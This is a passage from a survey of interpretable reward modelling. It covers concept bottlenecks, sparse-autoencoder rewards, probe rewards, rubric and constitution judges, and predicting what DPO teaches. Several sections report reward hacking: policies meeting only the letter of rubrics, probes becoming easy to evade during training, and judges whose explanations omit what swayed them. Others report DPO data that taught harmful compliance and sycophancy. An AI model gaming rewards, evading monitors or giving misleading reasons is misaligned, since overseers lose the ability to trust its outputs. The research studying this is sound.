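A concept bottleneck forces a network to predict named concepts first and then base its output only on those. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, apply this to reward models with ten concepts, including helpfulness, truthfulness and safety:

r(x, y) = w₁(x)·c₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀(x)·c₁₀(x, y).

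This approach resembles ArmoRM, but its labels record which of two responses is better on a concept, and the model predicts a range for each concept score rather than a single value. Laguna and colleagues criticise ArmoRM for repeating concepts, for having different ratings on different datasets, and for starting from a network that had already been trained on some of the same preference data.

Their main contribution is a way to choose which concept labels to buy. For each possible label, the method estimates

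information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions,

where the averages cover several plausible versions of the model. This is the same disagreement term that Bou and colleagues used for inferred rewards, applied here to single concept labels, so the method buys the labels on which those versions disagree most. (Laguna and colleagues print the two terms in the opposite order, which would make every gain zero or negative.)

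In tests on UltraFeedback, selecting labels this way improved the concept predictions faster than selecting them at random, while accuracy on preferences stayed about the same. The advantage disappeared with Llama 3 8B, a newer language model whose internal states already correlated strongly with the concepts. Laguna and colleagues suspect that the model's pretraining data included UltraFeedback.

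The experiment can't show that ten concepts are enough to explain human preferences. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and the researchers calculated each preference label as a weighted sum of them, so a reward model that also used a weighted sum of those concepts was bound to fit the data. Real annotators may care about something that isn't among the ten, and training could encode that information in one of the named scores. Researchers call this leakage, and Laguna and colleagues note that earlier work had found it in other concept bottlenecks.

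### Sparse features inside the reward model

SARM, the design in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, gets its parts from a sparse autoencoder and needs no concept labels. The researchers first train the autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using about a billion tokens of web text. They then discard the later layers and compute the score directly from the active features:

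r(x, y) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M.

In the version built from the 8-billion-parameter model, M is 65,536, but at most 192 features are active for any response. The score depends only on the features, so the sum is exact and omits no reconstruction error.

The feature names are less exact. GPT-4o wrote each name from texts that activate the feature. One feature labelled as ethical considerations has a positive weight, but it also activates on a stock offer to answer further questions. Another, labelled as derogatory and offensive, has a negative weight and activates on advice about living frugally and using aliases. Preference training also changes the layers that feed the autoencoder while the autoencoder stays fixed, so its inputs no longer match the internal states it was trained to separate.

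Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, use autoencoders that other researchers have already published. They pick the 128 features that are active more often in preferred responses and the 128 that are active more often in rejected ones. Each feature has a direction dⱼ in the internal state h, and the model computes

r(x, y) = MLP(h·d₁, h·d₂, …, h·d₂₅₆).

The MLP is a small neural network, so the score is no longer a sum of features with fixed weights. The MLP's inputs, the products h·dⱼ, also differ from the features' activations. The product can be large even when feature j is inactive, so a name based on the texts that activate the feature may not describe the input.

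SparseRM's accuracy depends only slightly on which features it uses. With the selected directions, it ordered 94.4 per cent of pairs correctly on PKU-SafeRLHF, 90.2 per cent on a set of adversarial prompts and 93.6 per cent on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. With 256 random directions, which have no meaning, the figures were 93.0, 88.0 and 90.7 per cent.

### Probes as rewards

A probe can also serve as the reward itself. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this approach at the interpretability company Goodfire to reduce false claims in long answers by Gemma 3 12B. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims with web search, then trained probes on Gemma's internal states to predict Gemini's verdicts.

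One probe finds factual claims in an answer and another estimates whether each is false. If a claim looks false, the policy can maintain it, retract it or correct it. The reward for a retraction or correction is

reward = legibility × relevance × probe's estimate that the response resolves the error.

The original Gemma model judges the first two factors in text, and separate probes grade retractions and corrections. Each probe has a stated purpose, so the reward is more specific than a general preference score. However, nobody can tell by looking at a probe why it reacts to a particular claim.

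The full system produced 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original model. Of this reduction, 10 points came from the policy making fewer errors and 13 from correcting errors afterwards. The other 35 points came from inserting the retractions and corrections into the answer while the policy was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The same monitoring and insertions reduced the untrained model's false claims by roughly 31 per cent, so training with the probes accounts for only part of the improvement.

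Without insertions, the policy's answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so it didn't achieve this by saying less. However, the probes caught only 56 per cent of the false claims, and the policy failed to resolve 42 per cent of those.

The main attraction of probes is their low cost. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini grade everything would have cost about $344,000. Probes also did better than asking Gemma to grade its own corrections. When each method chose the best of 256 attempts, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often.

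### Whether the probes survive training

A policy trained against a probe might learn to fool it instead of telling the truth. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the policy's text. The policy could change what it wrote but not how the frozen model processed it.

After training, the researchers ran the reward probes on the policy's own internal states as well as the original model's, and used each version to choose the best of 32 attempts. The two versions chose successful retractions and corrections about equally often. This shows that the probes still work on the changed network, though the result comes from a single training run. It doesn't directly test whether the policy had found wording that fools the probes, since such wording could fool both versions.

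Gemini's grades give better evidence on that question. The share of errors that the policy resolved was still rising after 360 training steps, without the decline that over-optimisation usually causes. But Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes, so this check would miss any mistakes the probes learned from it. Prasad and colleagues accept that the probes might still fail with longer training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that simpler probes, which averaged over a response or read only its last token, became easy to evade as responses grew longer during training. Its replacement probes use attention to pick out the relevant parts of a text, as Goodfire's do.

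### Accuracy, labels and edits

| Design | Accuracy against a black-box reward model | Labels | Effect of editing one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 89.0 against 83.6 on RewardBench | About 585,000 rated examples and a million preference pairs | Not tested |
| Sparse mixture of experts | 70.2% against 70.7% on Reddit data | Preference pairs | Preferences shifted as predicted |
| Concept bottleneck | Not compared | Preference pairs and selected concept labels | Not tested |
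| SARM | 73.6 against 71.8 on RewardBench 2 | About 80,000 preference pairs | Scores of safe answers rose |
| SparseRM | 94.4% against 94.7% on PKU-SafeRLHF | About 1,000 preference pairs per task | Not tested |
| Features as Rewards | Compared only with judge models | Gemini's verdicts on claims | Not tested |

ArmoRM outscored the reward model it started from, but it also learned from a great deal of extra data, so its lead doesn't show much about the effect of its readable design. The comparisons for SparseRM and the mixture of experts isolate that effect better, because the black-box versions used the same frozen network and training data. In both comparisons, the readable model scored at most half a point lower. However, an ordinary mixture of experts scored 72.9 per cent, so the terms that separated the experts lowered the score by 2.7 points.

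SARM's result is harder to interpret. It beat a Skywork model with nearly twice as many parameters. On another preference dataset, however, Wang and colleagues measured 75.7 per cent for SARM and 84.4 per cent for a sparse mixture of experts, though the mixture had the advantage of starting from a network already trained as a reward model.

SparseRM did slightly better than its black-box version at filtering training data. The researchers had a policy generate pairs of answers, filtered the pairs with each reward model, and trained the policy on the remaining pairs with DPO. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the trained policy ranked 79.9 per cent of pairs correctly with SparseRM as the filter, 78.7 per cent with the black-box version, and 78.1 per cent with no filter, so neither reward model made a large difference.

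The main practical reason to want readable parts is to be able to edit them, but only two of these designs have reported results from edits. Wang and colleagues changed the mixture's routing weights and found that its preferences shifted in the direction the expert descriptions predicted. The SARM researchers multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Scores rose for good answers to the safety questions in RewardBench 2 and barely changed for all other answers. But the researchers grouped bad answers to safety questions with answers on all other subjects, so the combined result could hide a rise in scores for the bad answers. They also didn't report whether the edited model ranked more pairs correctly.

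### Readable and faithful

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines a faithful attribution by two conditions. It must predict the effect of intervening on the model, and training must have prepared the model for that kind of intervention. SARM meets the first condition for its own arithmetic, since deleting the term for a feature that contributes 0.3 points lowers the score by exactly 0.3.

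That arithmetic doesn't show whether the feature's name is accurate. Wang and colleagues checked the descriptions with a version of WIMHF's fidelity measure, which correlates a language model's judgements with a part's actual values. On two datasets the correlations were 0.06 and 0.16 for SARM, 0.26 and 0.34 for the sparse mixture of experts, and 0.36 and 0.42 for Contribution-Contrast. Even the best of these descriptions captures only part of what its expert responds to. The SARM figures come from a single run by a team with a competing method, but they suggest that the labels on the parts of an exact sum can be very unreliable.

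Nadaf's patching experiments on ArmoRM showed that a part's contribution to the score can also be a poor guide to what caused it. Only ArmoRM's last step, the sum, is visible, and the frozen network that produces the ratings is as hard to interpret as any other network.

Mislabeled features matter most when a developer acts on the labels. A developer who wants a more ethical policy might raise the weight of SARM's feature for ethical considerations. That feature also responds to polite offers of further help, so the policy could get the extra reward by ending every answer with one. The edits to SARM and the mixture of experts changed the reward models' scores and preferences, but neither experiment trained a policy with the edited reward model to see what it would learn.

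## Rewards written in words

The designs in the previous section attach names to quantities that a network has already learned. Developers can instead start by writing down what a good response should do, then have a judge model rate how well each response complies. Anyone can read the criteria, but the judge that applies them is a large neural network, so researchers still have to find out what drives its ratings.

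### Judges that reason before scoring

A generative reward model writes an assessment of a response, and a program extracts the score from the text. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an older method that Wu also surveys, a language model's verdicts instead serve as labels for training an ordinary reward model, which gives a score without reasons.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a generative reward model from DeepSeek with 27 billion parameters. The model reads a prompt and one or more responses, writes principles for judging that prompt, criticises each response against them, and gives it a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Repeating this and adding up the scores gives finer distinctions. For example, if one response gets 7, 8 and 6 and another gets 7, 7 and 6, the totals are 21 and 20.

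The model thus writes its own criteria. It learns to do so from preference data, with a reward of 1 when the best response gets the highest score and −1 when it doesn't. This reward doesn't check whether the critique is true. Because some critiques are poor, a second reward model, an ordinary scalar one that gives no reasons, helps decide which samples to count.

Good principles seem to help. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, Gemma 2 27B scored 59.1 per cent without principles, 64.0 per cent with its own, and 68.0 per cent with principles that had led GPT-4o to correct verdicts. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles and 1.7 points from the selected ones. But the researchers selected those principles using the correct answers, which a developer wouldn't have for new prompts.

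A judge that reasons well on fixed examples may still be a poor source of rewards. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares judges that write out their reasoning with judges that print only "A" or "B". Both kinds learned to compare stories using labels from a larger "gold" judge, and the reasoning judges were more accurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But when the judges supplied preferences for training policies, the answer-only judges produced the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight comparisons. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the answer-only judge peaked at 961 Elo points, while the one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and later fell to 501.

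This doesn't show that written reasoning makes a judge easier to exploit. The two kinds of judge were trained with different methods, the gold judge was itself answer-only, and a small follow-up with another evaluator was inconclusive.

### Rubrics as rewards

With a rubric, the criteria exist before the judge sees a response. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a separate rubric for each prompt, with 7 to 20 criteria. The judge marks each criterion as satisfied (1) or not (0), and the reward is

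r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k),

where cⱼ is the mark for criterion j and wⱼ is its weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, worded so that avoiding the mistake earns credit, have a weight of 0.9.

Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe. Response A gives a blunt warning in technical language. Response B is friendly and asks good questions but never mentions bleeding.

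| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids telling the user to stop taking warfarin | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Asks what other medicines the user takes | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses plain language | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 1.9 / 3.6 = 0.53 | 2.6 / 3.6 = 0.72 |

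Response B wins even though it omits the one essential warning. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of weighted sums, since meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. It proposes grouping criteria that must all hold. If the first two rows earn their combined 1.9 points only when both are met, response A keeps its score of 0.53 and response B falls to 0.47. Anyone who reads the table can find the problem and propose this change, which isn't possible with an ordinary reward head.

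Gunjal and colleagues had language models, guided by reference answers, write the rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one experiment, they compared sources of reward using HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors.

| What the judge received in training | HealthBench score |
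|---|---|
| Only the prompt and response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer alone provides most of the improvement over the simplest judge, and a rubric made from that answer adds about 4 points. In these runs, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating from 1 to 10. This did better overall than the weighted sum, but it doesn't show how the judge balances the criteria. Using the same general criteria for every prompt did worse because they missed what particular prompts required.

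In the main experiments, training with rubrics gave a relative gain of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench over training with a judge that had no rubrics. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the final answers, so part of the gain could come from learning to write answers that this judge scores highly. The gain on GPQA-Diamond was smaller, at up to 7 per cent, but is less likely to have this problem because the test is multiple-choice science questions.

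### From a constitution to adjustable weights

A rubric for one prompt can be specific, while a constitution has to cover every prompt and usually leaves open how to balance its principles. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into a general rubric with a separate weight for each behaviour. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to divide the document into 329 items, each with a definition, a scoring scale, a source passage and notes for the judge. About 60 per cent of the items concern avoiding harm or being helpful.

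Each item had to describe a single behaviour, with a higher score always meaning more of it. An item for political balance therefore became two, one for how fully a response develops left-leaning arguments and one for right-leaning arguments. With a single item, a response that argues both sides could get the same score as one that argues neither.

Sycophancy and discrimination don't show in a single response, because praise may be deserved and a low rating of a job applicant may be fair. The judge therefore obtains a new response to the same prompt with the user's opinion or the person's demographic details removed, and scores how much the substance changes.

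Gaebler and colleagues used the 89 items that varied enough in their tests or that they needed for steering. For each prompt, they collected several candidate responses, and the model they planned to train scored every candidate on every item. The same model also read the full constitution and ranked the candidates. The researchers then fitted the weights β in

r(x, y) = β₁φ₁(x, y) + … + β₈₉φ₈₉(x, y),

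where φᵢ is the score on item i. They used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. The chance that a candidate comes first is exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all candidates, and the same rule then applies to those that remain. For candidates with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the ranking in that order has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49.

To change a model's behaviour, the researchers changed selected weights, picked the highest-scoring candidate for each training prompt and fine-tuned the model on those responses. They did this with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B.

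Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones moved all three models to the right, and the opposite change moved them to the left. The shift also appeared in seven groups of political topics left out of training. Gemma and Qwen covered at least the full range of positions among the existing models compared. Raising the weight on helpfulness made answers more helpful but also more harmful, so developers can choose a balance between the two but can't remove the trade-off by reweighting. The political and helpfulness adjustments were mostly independent, although a higher weight on helpfulness pushed some models, especially Gemma, towards liberal answers.

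The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weight fitted to Gemma's rankings rewarded it. The researchers could see this conflict and replace the reward with a penalty. They then asked the trained models to rate the same text twice, once after a user said they liked it and once after a user said they disliked it. A stronger penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings for all three models, including on arguments, a type of text the models had not seen in training.

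In another test, a model had to recommend one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, and the researchers changed a growing share of the preference labels to favour the stereotypical choice. Policies trained with five neural reward models learned the bias and carried it over to film recommendations, while those trained with the rubric barely changed. The rubric has an item for treating men and women differently but none for which sex is favoured for which job, so the reward cannot directly represent the stereotype.

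The comparison was somewhat uneven. The neural reward models learned from 400 hiring pairs, all of which could carry the added bias. The rubric's weights came from 200 such pairs and unaltered rankings from the other tests, which would have diluted the bias.

For the steering tests, Gaebler and colleagues prepared candidate responses that differed in the relevant behaviours, so the method only had to choose among them. They acknowledge that they have not tested reinforcement learning, in which a policy writes new responses and can exploit weaknesses in the judge. They also note that the method can't directly control behaviours missing from the rubric.

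### Whether a judge's reasons match its verdicts

The main objection to all these methods is that the policy learns from what the judge actually rewards, which may differ from the readable criterion the developer gave it. The judge's written reasons may also leave out what influenced its decision.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached irrelevant labels to pairs of answers that language models were judging. They labelled one answer as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped only the labels. For creative writing, the swap changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first answer by 71 percentage points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates. For factual questions, GPT-4o shifted by 30 points, also without mentioning them. Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates in 46 per cent of its explanations of factual verdicts, but they still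 influenced it, shifting its choices by 37 points. An earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (2025), likewise found that explanations never mentioned the labels that shifted verdicts.

An explanation that omits something can still be accurate in other respects. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A judge might prefer an answer mainly for its clarity and be swayed by the date only when the choice is close. But a developer who relied on the explanations to find biases would have missed the date bias almost completely. The judges in these tests are older models, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

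Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared judges' reasons with people's. They split expert annotators' explanations into separate points and measured how many of them a judge also gave. The best of 19 models gave only about 40 per cent. In one example, people preferred an advertisement partly because it stayed within a length limit. OpenAI's o3 checked the length, while the smaller o3-mini chose the same advertisement for its emojis and its claim to be within the limit.

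*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that model judges often reached the correct preference with a flawed critique, at rates from 26 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 44 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. This was very rare in mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer, whereas a guess between two responses is right half the time.

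These comparisons measure agreement with people, not faithfulness. A judge could have good reasons that the annotators didn't write down, or repeat human reasons that had no effect on its verdict. Training on reasons still helps. Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for correct verdicts, in proportion to how well its reasons matched the human ones. The match rose to 37 per cent, compared with 25 per cent after training on verdicts alone, and accuracy on two benchmarks was 3 and 7 per cent higher. Policies trained with the judge also improved at creative writing.

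### Policies that satisfy the letter of a rubric

Training gives a policy many chances to find a judge's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific prompts. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used, or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models from different companies checked the results. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

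With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. Most of what the policy seemed to have learned by the end was therefore wrong in the panel's view. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and showed no upward trend. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made similar kinds. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or merely addressed the right topic.

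The rubrics themselves had a separate problem that a better judge didn't solve. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of models using the rubrics preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts. When the same models judged overall quality without rubrics, they preferred the original policy on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

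The rubrics suggest a reason. About 90 per cent of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9 per cent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a medical answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the policy met more of the criteria for presence (up from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent) and slightly fewer of those for avoidance, while its answers grew longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with different weights, so they can't say how much of the decline the imbalance caused.

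### Better rubrics and better checks

One reply to the objection is to ask the judge smaller questions. In about a third of the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues classified, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted a response that met only one. Splitting such criteria should help, but then meeting an easy criterion can make up for failing a critical one, as in the warfarin example. The formula can prevent this by requiring both, even when the judge marks them separately.

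The wording of a question also matters. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had judges assess explanations of why a request had been denied. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84 to 89 per cent of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, including many that would have misled the person who made the request. One judge did far better when asked whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved, separating good advice from bad with an AUC of 0.97. But the researchers needed an exact check of the outcomes to learn which judge they could trust with this question.

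Asking a judge to consider set criteria before giving its verdict can also increase its bias towards longer text. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) padded one of two equivalent summaries with redundant text and tested five small open judges. The padding shifted verdicts towards the longer summary by 4 to 11 percentage points when the judges answered directly, and by 9 to 14 points when they first considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The shift was at most 2 points when they had to quote evidence for each criterion and then score from those notes without changing them. Part of this reduction may come from ties, which the judges declared much more often under this procedure.

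Other measures make it harder for a policy to exploit a single judge or list of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria during training and compares the training judge with a stronger one from another family. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training begins. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge so they can see when a policy starts to exploit each one.

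A panel reduces dependence on one model, but its members may share mistakes, so people still need to check it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the panel members agreed with expert graders about as well as experts agree with each other. Their F1 scores, which account for both missed and wrongly credited criteria, were 79 to 81 out of 100. Running such a panel throughout training is expensive, so as a cheaper warning sign, the researchers measured how much the policy's answers still changed when it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure closely followed the panel's scores and stopped improving at about the same time.

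### Preferences that people can edit

Written criteria are useful even with an imperfect judge, because they record what the developer intended. People can read them, dispute them and change them, as Gaebler and colleagues did with Gemma's reward for sycophancy. Wojtowicz and colleagues let the people whose preferences a model was learning do the same. Their method, described earlier, finds a small set of named dimensions for a type of choice, such as emotional depth for films or privacy for moral dilemmas.

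In the experiments on dilemmas and films, each participant made 20 choices. After each one, some participants saw three inferences about themselves and could either keep or remove each, while others could move each along a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". The person's weights θ minimise

loss on the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²,

where θ̄ summarises the person's feedback and μ sets how strongly it counts. With μ = 0, only the choices matter. The table shows the change in accuracy on choices left out of the fitting, in percentage points.

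| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding feedback by keeping or removing inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding feedback on the five-step scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All of these gains were statistically significant, but the small loss was not. Random dimensions are a weak baseline because most have little to do with the choice. A fairer comparison is with principal components, which capture as much of the variation between options as possible but have no names. The named dimensions predicted dilemmas better and films about equally well, so making the dimensions readable did not reduce accuracy here. Feedback helped most when a person had made only a few choices.

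In every version with feedback, participants preferred the summary of their tastes that reflected their feedback, even in the film version where keeping or removing inferences did not improve accuracy. People may therefore endorse a description of their values that predicts their choices no better than the one it replaced. A developer who lets users edit a reward still has to test the edits on new choices.

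## How learned preferences change the trained model

A preference in the data or the reward model matters in practice only if training passes it on to the policy. This is easiest to test with DPO, because the policy learns directly from the preference pairs. If chosen responses show more of some feature than rejected ones, the trained policy should show more of it too.

### Predictive data debugging

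Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Anatomy of Post-Training* at Goodfire, the company behind the probe rewards described earlier. They used Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built for its open Olmo 3 models. Their main model, Llama 3.1 8B, went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses, and then DPO on Dolci.

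Before the DPO stage, the researchers ran both responses in every pair through the SFT model and recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active. Single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so the researchers grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters. For each pair, a feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1 per cent of the tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. The pair's score for a cluster is the average over the cluster's features. For example, if four features in a cluster of ten pass the threshold only in the chosen response and one passes it only in the rejected response, the score is (4 − 1)/10 = 0.3.

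The researchers then sorted the pairs into 512 groups with similar content and calculated, for every group and cluster,

Δ = average score inside the group − average score outside it.

A positive Δ means that the labels in this group favour the concept more than labels elsewhere do. The subtraction removes differences found throughout the dataset, such as chosen responses activating more features of every kind because they are longer. The researchers formed the groups without regard to which response won, because otherwise the comparison would partly reflect the grouping itself.

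A second version of the method first finds prompts with similar features, then compares the chosen responses to them with the rejected ones. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that also rewards refusing ordinary requests for advice. Both versions need only the data and the model as it was before DPO, whereas Obj-Disco needs checkpoints from a finished training run.

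### What the R² of 0.9 measures

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues sampled answers to Dolci prompts from the model before and after DPO and measured how far each feature cluster had shifted. The predictions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the observed shifts (R² = 0.9) for the first version and 58 per cent for the second. The second version probably did worse because many of its prompt clusters make up only about 0.1 per cent of the data, too little to change the model noticeably.

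Goodfire's announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, cites the 0.9 as evidence that the company can predict "which behaviors DPO will amplify or suppress". The experiment was narrower than that claim, because its test prompts came from the training dataset and the same kind of feature was used for both the predictions and the outcomes. Both would therefore miss any change that the autoencoder can't represent. The figure also comes from only one model and one dataset. Predictions that fit well across many clusters can still be badly wrong for one that matters for safety.

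Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result. It is building the method into Silico, its platform for developers who train models, and it invites readers of the announcement to sign up for early access.

### A safety regression in Olmo's data

The first version of the method found Dolci pairs that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests. In some, the prompt presents a harmful request as part of a story, and the chosen response complies while the rejected one refuses. Bhalla and colleagues then ran standard safety tests on four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, before and after DPO. The largest was trained on the Tulu 3 preference data instead of Dolci. After DPO, the models complied with harmful requests more often. They also refused fewer harmless requests, so DPO seems to have made them less likely to refuse in general.

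Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* had already found a similar safety problem in the older OLMo 2, so the safety result was not a completely blind prediction. Ai2 (2026) describes the Olmo work as tracing a known regression to its source, and says Goodfire traced part of the regression to individual Dolci pairs. Goodfire could do this because Ai2 publishes the preference data, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes, which allowed Goodfire to change one component and compare the result with the official models.

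The second version found stranger behaviours, which are a better test of discovery because few people would have looked for them. DPO increased all four of those that the researchers followed up:

- praising users for nonsensical ideas about physics
- inventing web links in answers about sensitive topics
- writing fan fiction on questionable themes, including a cluster in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish
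- recognising which benchmark a question came from

General tests of sycophancy hardly changed after DPO, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the problem with physics.

### Changing what DPO teaches

Bhalla and colleagues tested four ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait. The last column shows how well each one preserved the model's refusals of harmful requests.

| Intervention | What changes during training | Effect on safety |
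|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Examples that teach the trait are absent or count for less | Can block the harm but can't strengthen refusals |
| Reward shaping | The reward loses points for the trait | Most consistent improvement |
| Activation steering | An added direction supplies the trait, so the weights need not learn it | Worked better on rejected responses than on chosen ones |
| Inoculation prompting | The prompt asks for the trait, and users later get the model without that prompt | No consistent improvement |

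Reward shaping replaces the reward with

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ·s(x, y),

where s measures how strongly the response shows the trait and λ sets the size of the correction. In the example from the first section, rewards of 0 and 2 gave two responses probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. If 1.5 of those 2 points came from bold text, subtracting them would change the probabilities to about 0.71 and 0.29. Reversing the sign of the correction strengthens a trait instead. The researchers used this to make a model more playful, but its general abilities declined roughly in proportion to λ.

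The researchers also planted traits by changing about 5 per cent of the SFT and preference data. One version of the model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to a general set of test questions. The interventions greatly reduced the planted traits, although removing individual tokens worked less well for diffuse traits such as cheerfulness. Goodfire says its pipeline also identified the goblins, but the experiment described in the paper tested removal, since the researchers had already extracted a direction for each trait from separate examples of it.

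Naturally occurring traits were harder to isolate. When the researchers targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold text, most methods also reduced others, such as tables and emojis. Sparse autoencoder features were more selective but removed less of the targeted formatting.

The best intervention reduced each of the four unusual behaviours on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links. Filtering out the fan fiction pairs did not stop DPO from increasing that behaviour. The SFT data contained a much larger cluster of similar stories, so the model had probably already learned to write them, and related preference pairs may have strengthened the behaviour. Goodfire acknowledges that it could not fully remove the links or the physics sycophancy.

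### Probe-based data attribution

The earlier OLMo 2 study started from a behaviour and searched for the training pairs that caused it. The SFT version of OLMo 2 7B refused harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. After DPO, the model often complied. Without the formatting instruction, both versions refused.

The researchers had another language model, Grok 4, write 150 such requests. They then averaged the SFT model's internal states over each response. The difference between the two versions' responses, averaged over all the requests, gave a direction for the new behaviour:

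v = average of (state for the DPO response − state for the SFT response).

For each training pair, the difference between the chosen and rejected responses was calculated in the same way and compared with v using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two directions match and −1 if they are opposite. In the pairs with the highest similarity, the chosen response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

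Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced harmful responses by 63 per cent on 120 new prompts. Swapping the labels on the top pairs reduced them by 78 per cent but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. This is stronger evidence than the relabelling of LMArena data, which tested only a reward model, because these experiments changed the policy itself. Dropping the responses written by the worst four of the dataset's twenty language models reduced harmful responses by 84 per cent.

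The probe cost about $30 to run, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a judge model. It did better than both when the researchers removed many pairs, but worse when they removed only a few.

Filtering may work less well in other settings. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes a similar test on 25,000 SFT examples, which compared probes, a judge model and variants of Goodfire's method with random removal. The results were disappointing. Filtering the data for one training stage can't remove a behaviour that the model learned in an earlier one, and it may not help much if thousands of remaining examples teach the same thing.

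### Olmo's values at each stage

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) measures the values of Olmo 3 7B more directly than feature clusters or harmful answers do. Its test, which comes from Anthropic, uses 43,960 queries that each force an implicit choice between two of 265 values. In one scenario, a decision about pricing sets equal access against business sustainability.

For each query, Claude Opus 4 wrote 14 example responses, seven for each of two values, ranging from strongly opposed (0) to strongly in favour (6). A judge model uses these examples to rate Olmo's answer on both scales, and the value on which the answer rates higher wins. A Bradley-Terry model then converts the results into a score for each value.

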